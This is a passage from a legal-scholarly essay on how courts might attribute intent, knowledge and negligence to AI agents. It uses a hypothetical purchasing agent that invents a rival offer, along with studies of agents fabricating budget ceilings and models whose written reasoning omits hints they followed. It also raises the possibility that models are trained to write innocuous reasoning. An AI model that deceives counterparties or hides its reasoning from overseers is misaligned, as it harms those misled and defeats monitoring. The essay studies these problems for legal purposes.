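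The reference set causes more trouble, because somebody has to choose it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man with two job offers, each paying $1,000. One would impress his girlfriend and the other would please his parents, and he takes the first. Compared with not working at all, he intends to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. A defence lawyer could likewise choose a comparison that favours the purchasing agent. If the only alternative is a different lie that would have won the same discount, the agent no longer intends the discount. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a default such as doing nothing, and sometimes adding what society regards as the moral choice. Honesty is the obvious comparison for a lie, but choosing it because it is the moral choice brings a moral judgment into what should be a finding of fact.

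The verdict can also depend on how an expert draws the causal model. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student studies because she wants good grades and the job they will bring. If she could have the grades without studying, she would get the job too, so the grades alone are enough to explain why she studies, and the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job. The result changes if the model includes a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment at getting the grades. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way. This is tolerable in a theory but would be a problem in a trial, because each side would hire an expert to draw its own model.

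Ashton objects that the definition requires assigning utilities to situations that make no sense, such as an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded. The purchasing agent's calculation has the same weakness because it assigns a cost to a situation where the seller believes in a rival offer that nobody has mentioned.

### The lost commission and the bomb on the plane

Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which covers a person's aims, from oblique intent, which covers virtually certain side effects. The definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner covers only direct intent, so under it the plane owner does not intend to kill the passengers. An English jury could find that he does, because the direction from *R v Woollin* allows it to find that a defendant intended a death if the death was virtually certain to result and he appreciated that. The American counterparts are knowledge in the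 *Model Penal Code* and the substantial-certainty rule in tort.

Ashton turns this into a test for algorithms. An agent that does a in order to bring about y obliquely intends a separate result x if, on the agent's own estimate, either

P(x | a) > C or P(x | a and y) > C,

where C is a level of probability that counts as almost certain. The first inequality covers results that almost always follow from the action, and the second covers results that almost always follow if the action succeeds. Suppose the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off. The probability that the passengers die is then 0.015, far below any sensible threshold. But if the insurer pays, the plane must have exploded, and the probability that the passengers died is 1. The owner obliquely intends their deaths, and cannot defend himself by pointing out that he bought a bad bomb.

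On this definition, the purchasing agent intends the lost commission, at least obliquely, because the salesperson is almost certain to lose it if the lie succeeds and the price falls to $80,000. So the finding that the agent merely foresaw the loss helps a defendant only under rules that require purpose. Oblique intent is also easier to prove, because a court needs to know that the agent was aiming at something else but doesn't need its utility function to establish exactly what.

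The high threshold excludes ordinary errors that Ayres and Balkin's presumption would count as intended. England once had an objective rule like theirs for murder. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), the House of Lords held that a person intends the foreseeable, natural consequences of an act. Ashton notes that the law soon moved away from this rule because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

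Oblique intent also has awkward cases. If a father throws his child out of a burning house to save its life, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury, then under the definition as it stands he intends the injury. The criminal lawyer J. C. Smith proposed an exception for people whose purpose is to avoid the result in question, but it covers the father only if his purpose was to avoid serious injury as well as death. For a surgeon who has to cut into a patient, Ashton would rely on the defence of necessity or the doctrine of double effect, which are outside the theory of intention. Ashton also doesn't give C a value, so a court would have to decide how certain "almost certain" is.

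Ashton's definition of direct intent is less successful. An agent directly intends x by doing a if it could have done something else, can observe or infer whether x happens, expects that a could cause x, and aims at x. The result need not be likely, so an assassin who tries a shot from very far away intends to kill. Necessary steps towards an intended result are also intended. In an English case from 1960, a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption still intended to corrupt a public official. This rule fits the purchasing agent well, since the seller's false belief is a step towards the lower price.

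Read literally, the condition about aims is too broad. Ashton lets a court infer that an agent aimed at x whenever it had an available alternative a′ that it thought less likely to cause x, that is, whenever P(x | a′) < P(x | a). The condition is meant to cover someone who points a loaded gun at a person's head, fires, and denies having aimed to hurt anyone. But it also covers almost any foreseen risk that a safer choice would have reduced. The purchasing agent, for example, would count as having directly intended the salesperson's loss of the commission, because honesty was less likely to cause it. The distinction between direct and oblique intent then disappears. Ashton concedes that a self-driving car that always chose the least harmful option might never leave the garage.

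### Testing a model whose goals nobody can read

These calculations use the agent's own beliefs, and most also use its preferences. Those were easy to stipulate for the purchasing agent, but nobody can inspect a language model and find its utility function. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that an investigator can apply without looking inside the agent.

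Their starting point is close to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. An agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that another action would also cause it would make that other action just as good for the agent. In symbols, an agent that follows a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation, intends the outcomes in a set Y if some alternative policy π′ satisfies

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ | Y as under π, in circumstances W)

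and both Y and W are as small as possible. The new element is W, the particular circumstances in which the agent intends the outcome. Ward and colleagues introduce it because of a problem with the earlier definition. Imagine a recommendation algorithm that shows people addictive videos to keep them watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result of all for the algorithm, although it can do nothing to bring it about. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends people to watch only when they are asleep. Ward and colleagues' version gives the sensible answer, that it intends the viewing it causes.

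They then replace the comparison of utilities with a comparison of behaviour. If Γ(M) is the policy the agent chooses in an environment M, the agent intends Y when

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y guaranteed in W),

again with Y and W as small as possible. An investigator guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that makes the best possible choice however the environment changes, and that departs from its usual policy only when it gains by doing so.

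An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows why such a test is useful. Researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far right, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When they then placed a coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level. It had never intended to get the coin, although anyone watching it earlier would have said that it was trying to. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change its route for the coin and so passed the test.

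Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat the problem alone. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Because the answer changed once help was coming, the behavioural definition implies that the model intended its first answer to get the user to seek help. In another conversation, the model had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but continued if the user said "apple".

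In one trial, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Guaranteeing that the user had the knowledge changed the model's behaviour, so on a literal reading of the test, the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations, and the test cannot distinguish between them. The model may not have recognised the recipe until the user named it, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have recognised the recipe from the start but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user named the explosive, in which case teaching the user may have been intentional.

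The same difficulty would affect the purchasing agent. An investigator could rerun the negotiation with the price already fixed at $80,000 and see whether the agent still invents a competitor. If it stops, that suggests it lied to get the price. But mentioning a fixed price in the prompt changes more than the price, and the agent's messages may also vary randomly between runs. Ward and colleagues' GPT-4 trials are demonstrations with single conversations, so they don't show how often the test gives a wrong result. Chiappetta and Mahari's unvalidated score doesn't provide that error rate either.

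The behavioural definition may also ascribe intention to a very broad range of adaptive systems, as Ward and colleagues admit. By this definition, a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it turns on the heating and would not do so if the room were sure to warm up anyway. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of anything like a human intention, and a court would have to justify attaching legal consequences to it on other grounds.

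### How lay people judge machines

Jurors will not do these calculations. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested what people do instead. Its 513 American participants each read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company, or an AI robot that could make its own decisions. The versions also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether anyone fell ill.

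Jarvis's knowledge affected judgments of wrongness and blame much more than the type of agent Jarvis was. Stuart and Kneer measured these effects with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that one factor explains after removing what the others explain. For knowledge, it was 0.189 for wrongness and 0.219 for blame. For agent type, it was 0.001 for wrongness and 0.038 for blame.

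Participants said that the robot knew about the pollution roughly as readily as they said that the human did. To check whether people were speaking loosely, Stuart and Kneer also offered more cautious wordings, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". People did not prefer these for the robot (the effect was 0.004 and not statistically significant). Participants also distinguished knowing from wanting. Even when Jarvis knew about the pollution, the average participant tended to disagree that Jarvis wanted it, whichever kind of agent Jarvis was.

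Oddly, when people fell ill, the robot got less blame than the human or the company, and less than a robot whose pollution hurt nobody. The difference between the two robots was barely significant where the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant where it did not (p = 0.078). With only about 43 participants per version, the finding needs repeating. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when somebody has been hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible instead of blaming the machine. A separate paper by Kneer on the experiment raises the opposite worry, that blaming robots will take blame away from their owners and designers. The questions were only about Jarvis, so the answers cannot show which is right.

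César Hidalgo and his co-authors came to a different conclusion in *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book that compares Americans' reactions to the same scenarios with a human or a machine in the main role. The book draws on more than 80 randomised experiments, according to the group's follow-up, *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022). People judged machines mainly by the harm they did. For humans, the best predictor of people's judgements was harm multiplied by perceived intention, so a human who caused an accident was judged less harshly than a machine (*Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Scientific American). Hidalgo said in an interview with City Journal, *Man Judging Machine*, that people either regard a human's act as intentional or excuse it completely, whereas they see less intention in machines but never quite excuse them.

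The two sets of findings suggest different verdicts on the purchasing agent. If jurors think like Stuart and Kneer's participants, they will care a great deal whether the agent knew there was no rival offer. Jurors who think like Hidalgo's participants will look at the $15,000 loss and may not care whether the agent lied or misread an old quotation. The findings may differ because Stuart and Kneer told people what Jarvis knew, while the book's analysis relies on the intention people perceived. A trial is more like the second situation, because what the agent knew is usually in dispute. But neither project used jurors who had heard evidence and argued with each other, so predictions about verdicts are guesses.

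How an agent is described may also affect how people judge it. *Attributions of Intent and Moral Responsibility to AI agents* (Ayad, 2024) describes experiments in which people appeared to judge an AI agent more leniently when it was part of a human social network. A company might therefore do better to present its purchasing agent as a member of the team than as procurement software.

Judges' instructions may not correct any of this. Malle and Nelson (2003) argue that people already have a working concept of intention, which interferes when the law asks them to use a slightly different one. They propose that the law keep the everyday concept where it suits legal purposes. Oblique intent is likely to confuse jurors, who might naturally say that the purchasing agent knew about the lost commission but didn't intend it. Ordinary usage is not entirely consistent either, because people are more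 willing to call a side effect intentional if it is bad, which psychologists call the Knobe effect.

A judge could avoid much of the difficulty by leaving out the word "intend" and asking the jury to decide two questions of fact. Would the agent have sent the message if the seller's price had not depended on it? When it sent the message, did the agent have any information that a rival offer existed? The answers would cover reliance and falsity separately, and the jurors would not have to agree on whether software has a mind. If Hidalgo is right, the judge should also have the jury answer both questions before it considers how much the seller lost.

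## Inferring intention from an agent's conduct and records

A jury needs evidence to decide whether the purchasing agent lied to get the discount and whether it had any information about a rival offer. With human defendants, the evidence is mostly circumstantial. In *Spies v. United States* (1943), a tax case that Gervais and Nay cite, the Supreme Court said that a jury could infer wilful evasion from conduct such as keeping a second set of books or destroying records. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man took rusting bomb casings from an Air Force practice range, sold them as scrap, and said he had thought they were abandoned. The Court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had presumed criminal intent from the taking itself. The jury should have weighed all the circumstances, including that he took the casings openly.

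An AI agent can leave a fuller record than a person, because its operator can store the instructions it received, the files it opened, the searches it ran, the notes it wrote to itself and every message it sent. Lawyers have little experience judging what such a record proves.

### Fifty servers and a hundred negotiations

In a May 2026 white paper, Gervais and Nay used two experiments to test whether agents behave in the ways from which courts infer purpose. In the first, an agent had to build a working web server with user logins. The test environment repeatedly obstructed the work: software packages were missing, the system refused access to files, another program occupied the network port the server needed, and the configuration became corrupted halfway through. The experiment had fifty trials, with the order and severity of the failures randomised.

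The agent never switched to a different goal in any of the fifty trials, so Gervais and Nay report a "goal drift rate" of zero. When it gave up, it explained what had blocked it and did not hand over something easier. It almost never repeated a failed command and instead tried another method, in some trials changing the programming language or writing cryptographic code by hand. It finished most often when all four kinds of failure occurred at once. Gervais and Nay think this is because small repairs were hopeless in those trials, so the agent started again with a new design. In several of the trials they counted as "gave up", the agent had written complete code that the sabotaged environment could not run. They compare this to an attempted crime, where the intention can be real even though success was impossible.

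In the second experiment, the simulated software negotiation, agents made up budget ceilings, opened with extreme demands, traded concessions, and wrote contract terms that nobody had given them. To secure a wider deal, an agent occasionally took a position that temporarily went against its instructions. The agents usually agreed in fewer than half the permitted exchanges. Gervais and Nay conclude that misrepresentations like the made-up ceilings are a predictable result of letting agents negotiate, which would make it harder for a company to claim that its agent's bluff surprised it.

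### Purpose or competence?

Seeing no drift in fifty trials does not establish that the agent never drifts, since an agent that drifted in 6 per cent of trials would still get through fifty without drifting about one time in twenty. The bigger problem is that the agent was persisting towards a goal it had been assigned, which was to build a server. Nobody in a lawsuit would contest that it had that goal, but they would contest whether it was aiming at something nobody assigned, such as making a seller believe something false. Persistence towards a server is no evidence about that.

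Persistence also helps an agent do its job well. An ordinary installation script tries a second source when the first fails, and few people would say that the script has a purpose of its own. Under the functional definitions, adapting to obstacles counts towards intention, but an observer still has to work out which result the agent is adapting towards. The game-playing agent that seemed to be pursuing a coin, but was really heading for the end of the level, was persistent too. In the server case, a useful control would have been to tell the agent midway that nobody needed the server any more and see whether it stopped.

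Gervais and Nay had no control condition and no human engineers for comparison. They don't name the model they tested, so nobody else can repeat the trials on it. They list five measures for the server experiment, including the number of approaches tried and the rate of recovery, but give a figure only for goal drift. They list five more for the negotiations and give almost no numbers.

The invented budgets are also hard to interpret. The instructions specified no budget, so an agent that claimed a spending limit was not contradicting them. It may have been bluffing, or filling in a missing detail about an imaginary company. Giving the buyer's agent a real budget of, say, $100,000 and checking whether it claimed to have less would help distinguish these explanations. Another version could tell both agents to make only true statements.

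Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed the experiments, ran them and did the first evaluation "with minimal human steering". Gervais and Nay present this as another example of how much an agent can do without direction. It is also a weakness, because software made the first judgment about whether other software had kept to its goal. A reader would want to know how many of those judgments a person checked.

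Nay has a commercial interest in the subject. He is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells legal AI agents and agents that supervise other companies' agents. In July 2026, the company announced that it had raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.2 billion (Norm Ai, 2026). It writes in *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* that it is planning for AI agents to run much of the economy and is building the legal infrastructure for that. If courts treated agents' conduct as intentional and charged it to the companies that deploy them, those companies would have more reason to buy supervision. His interest makes the missing figures and controls matter more, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

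The same post gives "intentionality scores" for Anthropic's models, which rose from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku (released March 2024) to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Experts scored the models on autonomy, persistence, signals of reliance or assent, and how far they departed from the prompt while still pursuing an intelligible objective. A score that includes autonomy and persistence will tend to rise as models get better at their work, so it cannot be used to separate purpose from competence either.

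### Why should opacity count?

Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional:

- autonomy and initiative, meaning how far the agent chose its own means;
- goal persistence;
- inducement of reliance, meaning design that predictably leads people to trust the agent;
- opacity, meaning that nobody can properly explain or reconstruct what the agent did;
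- deployment context, meaning whether the agent works somewhere risky, such as health care or finance, or with vulnerable people.

Gervais and Nay don't assign weights to the factors or say how many are enough. Autonomy is relevant but ambiguous. They think the case for attribution gets stronger as the gap between the instructions and the behaviour widens, but a malfunction can also produce a wide gap. If the agent induced the seller to rely on its message, that is good evidence that the seller was reasonable to believe it. It may also reveal something about the designers, but it doesn't show what the agent was aiming at when it wrote a particular sentence.

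Opacity is a stranger choice. A fact is evidence of a lie only if it is more likely to be present when there was a lie than when there was a mistake. In symbols,

odds of a lie after seeing E = odds before × P(E | lie) / P(E | mistake).

If E is the fact that nobody can explain the model's inner workings, both probabilities are the same, because the model is equally opaque when it lies and when it misreads a file. The fraction is then 1, and the odds do not change. Gervais and Nay themselves call opacity "a structural feature" of how developers build these systems. Because nearly every system is opaque, opacity can't help a court tell one case from another.

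Gervais and Nay argue mainly from fairness, since plaintiffs would usually lose if they had to trace a harm through a process that nobody can reconstruct. They would let courts ask for less proof or draw an adverse inference against a defendant who controlled the system and can't explain it. An adverse inference makes sense when a company has deleted its logs, because a company with something to hide has more reason to delete them. It makes much less sense when a company has kept all its records and still can't explain a neural network, because it would penalize careful companies along with careless ones.

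Deployment context has a similar problem. Gervais and Nay want a "lower threshold" for finding intention in risky settings, which may be justified because mistakes there do more harm. But the same false sentence from the same agent would then be a lie when sent to a hospital and perhaps only an error when sent to an equipment dealer. Negligence law already requires more care in risky settings. Gervais and Nay could reply that the factors were never meant to discover a fact about the agent, since they write that the factors "do not establish intent metaphysically". In that case, a judge should use the last two factors to decide which side has to prove what, and shouldn't offer them to a jury as signs that the agent meant to deceive.

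### Evidence about the people behind the agent

Mukherjee and Chang use an agent's characteristics as evidence of what people intended, foresaw and neglected. They call their method a "permeable legal fiction" because a court looks through the agent to the people who shaped it. They later build their three proxies into a causal graph for dividing blame.

Goal-directedness serves as a proxy for intent, and the evidence is whatever developers used to set the system's goals, such as a reward function, which scores behaviour during training, or the examples used to adapt a finished model. If a developer rewarded a system for getting round copyright protections, that would be direct evidence of an intention to infringe. If a system instructed to maximise user engagement "at all costs" produced harmful content, the instruction would instead be evidence of recklessness or negligence. Mukherjee and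 Chang compare a system's goals to a corporate policy, from which courts already infer a company's intent.

Predictive processing, the system's ability to model its surroundings and estimate what will happen, stands in for foresight. Many commercial systems calculate risk scores or log warnings that an output may break a rule. If a developer's software had flagged a kind of message as risky, the developer could hardly call the resulting harm unforeseeable. Courts have used manufacturers' internal documents this way for decades, including Ford's cost-benefit analyses in the litigation over Pinto fuel fires.

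The third proxy, safety architecture, stands in for the standard of care, and Mukherjee and Chang assess it with Judge Learned Hand's formula. A defendant is careless to omit a precaution if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose checking every claim about a competitor would cost the buying company $2 per negotiation, and without the check one negotiation in 100 would contain a lie costing the seller $15,000. The expected loss is $150 per negotiation, which exceeds the $2 burden, so omitting the check is careless.

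These proxies work best when someone's choice reveals their intent. Rewarding an agent for deception is good evidence of intent to deceive, but rewarding it for low prices shows only that the developer wanted low prices, which is lawful. The safety proxy concerns carelessness, so it does not help the seller prove fraud. Even a perfect account of the developer's choices may not show whether this agent had any basis for what it wrote in this negotiation.

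### What the agent was told

O'Keefe et al. look for the agent's own state of mind, or its functional equivalent, and suggest several sources of evidence. The plainest is the information the agent has been given. They think an agent might count as knowing what its developer taught it in later training, or what appeared frequently in its original training data, in addition to what it receives while running. They compare this to the rule that a company has notice of what is in its own records.

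The comparison holds for the files an agent opened during the job, but it is weaker for training data. A company's records are finite and mostly about its own business, while a large model may have learned from much of the public internet, including many false statements. Mukherjee and Chang face the same difficulty when they treat knowledge "embedded" in training data as a ground for attributing foresight to developers. Without limits, this approach would treat a developer as having foreseen nearly every harm described online. Mukherjee and Chang leave courts to work out those limits.

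An agent's instructions are also evidence of its intention, because developers train models to follow them. "Get the lowest price" gives the purchasing agent something like a motive, though an honest buyer has the same one. An instruction to say whatever works would be much stronger evidence of wrongful intent. O'Keefe et al. would also look at how the developer trained the model to behave, what behaviour people around the agent tolerated, the agent's written reasoning, and scientific studies of its internal workings. They would let the jury or judge consider "the whole bundle of factors". This resembles the law professor Mihailis Diamantis's proposal for corporate crime, in which each side tells a story about the circumstances and the jury infers the most likely state of mind.

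O'Keefe et al. note Erin Sheley's objection that jurors infer a corporation's state of mind from its conduct using intuitions they developed on other people, which may be unreliable for something that isn't human. An AI agent makes this problem worse in one way because, unlike a corporation, it writes fluent first-person English. Anyone who reads "I should mention another offer" in a log will find it hard not to picture a person thinking it.

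### Can a court rely on written reasoning?

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. O'Keefe et al. liken this text to a person's written explanation of what they were doing and why. If an agent wrote that a message would produce a certain result, O'Keefe et al. would take that as good evidence that the agent knew it would. But they warn against inferring innocence from reasoning that contains nothing incriminating.

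Their caution is well founded. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to an answer, and checked whether a model that followed a hint mentioned the hint in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When models had come to exploit hints more through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. This last case most closely resembles a commercial agent trained to get good prices.

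Later results look better, but not uniformly. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve models whose developers publish their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The hints included a professor's supposed opinion and an answer key supposedly obtained without permission. Models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. By type of hint, the rate was highest for the answer key (79.4 per cent) and lowest when the model was told it had chosen the same answer before (35.5 per cent).

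An expert witness could make these figures look better or worse. Classifying the same answers with a different automated method raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost double the earlier result. Young suggests this was because the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the definition of an acknowledgement was broader. All the questions were multiple-choice, a very different task from bargaining over equipment.

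Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers, using a cruder keyword search. Models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but in only about 28.6 per cent of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. But the answers may omit the hint simply because the prompt asked the model to select one option, and a short answer leaves most things out. Under either explanation, a litigant who obtains only the messages an agent sent will miss much of what its reasoning contains.

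A separate problem is whether the written steps affect what the model then does. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a small Google model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, had answered correctly. They altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. On school mathematics, the model silently ignored the altered step and still got the right answer 94.5 per cent of the time. It followed the altered step to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 40.9 per cent on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The written steps therefore had more effect where the model found the task difficult. A model trained for reasoning generally followed altered steps less often.

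This affects the two parts of fraud differently. To prove that the agent lied in order to lower the price, the seller wants to show that the written plan led to the message, but on an easy task the plan may have had little effect on the message. Knowledge is easier to show. If the agent wrote "no other supplier has stock" before claiming a rival offer, it had that information at the time, even if the sentence had no effect on what it wrote next.

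Critics of these tests argue that a model's reasoning can be useful without being complete. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who think it may still be highly informative for people monitoring the model. Courts are in a similar position, since they routinely hear from witnesses who leave things out, but they need some idea of how much is missing.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to connect the numbers inside a model with ideas that people understand. O'Keefe et al. hope that this work will eventually show, without relying on the model's own account, whether the model foresaw a consequence and whether it treated that consequence as a reason to act.

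The methods are not ready for that. According to Jia and Mu, circuit tracing, which follows a computation through a model step by step, can distinguish genuine reasoning from rationalisation, but it is very laborious and works only on individual examples. The restriction to individual examples matters less in court than in a laboratory, because a trial may be about a single message. Access to the model could be the bigger obstacle. The buying company runs its agent on another firm's model, and if that firm keeps the weights private, an outside expert would need its cooperation.

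Another method, which needs fewer resources, is to train a probe, a small program that learns to predict something about a model from its internal activity. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether Gemma would ignore an altered step, correct it or follow it, and the probes were right 99.9 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 75 per cent when Jia and Mu replaced the faulty labels on their training examples with better ones. A probe for lying would need thousands of correctly labelled lies, so someone would first have to decide what counts as a lie. Jia and Mu also tried to change the model's behaviour by pushing its internal activity in the directions the probes had identified, and mostly failed. The probes may therefore have detected something that accompanies the behaviour without causing it.

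### The purchasing agent's log

Suppose the buying company kept a complete log showing that the agent searched for other suppliers and found two, neither with the equipment in stock. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the seller would make concessions if it thought the buyer had an alternative. It then sent the message about the $80,000 offer. When the seller asked who had made the offer, the agent named a firm that appears nowhere in its files.

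The search results are the best evidence of what the agent knew, because ordinary software recorded them and they don't depend on the model's account of itself. They show that the agent had looked for a rival and had no offer from one. The invented name is the best evidence of purpose. It again shows persistence, this time in keeping up the seller's false belief, which is the point in dispute. The sentence about an alternative adds less than a jury might suppose, since an honest buyer could think the same thing and then look for a real alternative.

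An expert could test that sentence by adapting Jia and Mu's method. The expert would delete the sentence, restart the agent from that point a hundred times, and compare the results with a hundred restarts that kept it. If the agent claimed a rival offer in 60 of the runs with the sentence and 10 of the runs without it, the sentence probably contributed to the claim. The test requires the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn by the time of trial. Gervais and Nay recommend that regulators require logging and version control, which would help.

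A different log could point to a mistake. It might show that the agent opened a two-year-old quotation for $80,000, recorded it as a competitor's price, and sent the seller a copy when asked. The agent would then have had some basis for its claim, although a bad one, and would not have tried to hide the quotation's age from the seller. The seller might still argue that the agent was reckless, because the date was on the quotation.

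A log is hardest to interpret when it contains no invented name, no old quotation and only bland reasoning, with no mention of a rival until the message itself. The company will argue that an agent with a plan to deceive would have written it down. The strength of that argument depends on how often models disclose what drives them. Suppose the jury starts with even odds between a deliberate lie and a mistake, and assume that an agent without a plan would never write one down. If agents disclose such plans 69.7 per cent of the time, as in Young's test, the absence of a written plan reduces the probability of a lie from 50 to about 23 per cent. At the 25 per cent that Chen and colleagues found for Claude, the probability falls only to 43 per cent, and at 2 per cent it barely changes. Nobody has measured the rate for agents that negotiate, so a court should not give much weight to the absence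 of a written plan.

The company may also have kept none of the agent's reasoning. If it deleted the text after the seller complained, a jury could hold that against it, as in *Spies*. If it never stored any, to save money or on a lawyer's advice, the inference is weaker unless a law required it to keep records. Courts should be wary of rewarding that choice, because companies will store less reasoning if only incriminating reasoning matters in court. Developers could also train their models to write harmless reasoning regardless of what the models go on to do, which would be harder to detect.

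## Choosing the reasonable actor an AI agent is compared with

A seller who cannot prove that the purchasing agent lied may still be able to show that it was careless. The seller would argue that a reasonable actor checks that a rival offer exists before mentioning one. A court then has to decide who this reasonable actor is. O'Keefe et al. imagine a reasonable person with the agent's information and cognitive capabilities, but no real person fits that description.

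The choice of reasonable actor can decide the case. Suppose an AI agent relied on an expired quotation, and only one page of a 4,000-page supplier file showed that it had expired. A human clerk might reasonably have missed that page. But other AI agents could have read the whole file in minutes, so a court that compares the agent with them might call the same mistake careless.

### The ordinary reasonable person

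The obvious candidate is the reasonable person, the imagined person with whom courts already compare human defendants. Rane (2024) argues in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that AI systems that deal with the public should meet at least the standard the law sets for a person in the same situation. Judges and juries would set that standard, as they do now, from their own experience of how people behave. The reasonable person behaves better than the average person, who, as Rane notes, may occasionally text while driving.

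The standard makes little allowance for a defendant's weaknesses. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack at the edge of his property and ignored his neighbour's repeated warnings that it was a fire hazard. It caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property. The man pleaded that he wasn't intelligent enough to see the danger, but the court held him to ordinary prudence. Rane concludes that nobody can excuse the harm an AI model does on the grounds that such models are known to be erratic.

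Rane also thinks the type of mistake matters, whereas most evaluations only count mistakes. People can work around an error they understand. A seller who hears a surprisingly low price from a human buyer might suspect an outdated quotation and ask to see it. People are less prepared for software that makes up its sources. For example, a Manhattan judge fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

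Jurors can picture a person in the agent's position, but they must decide which of the agent's circumstances that person shares, such as whether an imagined buyer gets a week to read the supplier file or only the few minutes the agent took. Even in ordinary cases, courts have trouble finding out what people consider reasonable. According to *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025), critics often accuse judges of relying on elite intuitions, juries have biases of their own, and only wealthy litigants can afford surveys. Opinions also differ from place to place. Rane gives the example of conservation software, built in an American laboratory, that monitors African national parks for poachers and may not distinguish them from farmers protecting their livestock.

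For some systems, human behaviour is the wrong target. Rane would let programs that play Go or predict protein shapes behave in ways no human would, as long as they stay within those tasks.

### The human who does the same job

A court could instead use a competent person in the same line of work, such as an experienced buyer for the purchasing agent or a physician for diagnostic software. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) reports Gerstner's suggestion that the vendor of an "expert system", a program meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment, should meet the standard of an expert or at least of a professional. Bills in Rhode Island would give developers a defence if the human standard was met.

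This comparison would remove an oddity that the legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn describes. The law has traditionally treated algorithms as mere tools, so a wrong diagnosis from an algorithm falls under different rules than the same wrong diagnosis from a doctor.

Professions largely set their own standard of care. Under the English *Bolam* test, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper, provided the practice also survives "logical scrutiny". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects AI developers to use this test by showing that they followed industry standards. But those are standards for developing AI, not for buying, so meeting them does little to show whether a developer's software behaved like a competent buyer.

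A young industry may also have poor habits. Outside the professions, American courts do not generally let an industry's custom decide whether conduct was reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm, and working radios would have warned the crews. Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible even though most tugs did not carry a reliable set, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

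Many jobs have no professional body to consult. Buyers of industrial equipment have customs, but a court would struggle to find an accepted practice for bluffing. An agent's abilities also don't match those of any one kind of worker. The purchasing agent may read contracts faster than a lawyer but misunderstand a date that a trainee would get right.

### The reasonable computer

American law usually judges a person who injures someone by whether they were careless, whereas the supplier of a machine that causes the same injury is likely to face strict liability. In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) argues that this difference discourages automation even where it would save lives. He would make a supplier liable only for negligence if it proved that its autonomous machine was safer than a reasonable person. A court would then compare what the machine did with what a reasonable person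 would have done. Eventually, he would have courts judge people by the standard of machines.

In a later stage, once computers are safer than people and practical to use, the computer would become the standard for everyone. Abbott imagines a driver travelling at 40 miles per hour who hits a child who has run into the road 150 feet ahead. Today, the driver might not be liable if a reasonable driver could not have stopped in time. Under Abbott's standard, the child's lawyers could show that a self-driving car of the same model stops in about 100 feet, and the driver would be liable however hard he had tried to stop. There would be exceptions where no computer was available, where it cost too much, or where a regulation or something else required a human.

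Abbott considers a simpler rule, that reasonable people use self-driving cars once these are safer than human drivers, and rejects it with an example. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times safer than a human in general but only half as safe on ice. A woman who is driving herself skids on black ice where a careful human driver would also have skidded. The simpler rule makes her liable for driving at all, although she was the safer driver in those conditions. Under the reasonable computer standard, she is probably not liable because the computer would probably have crashed too.

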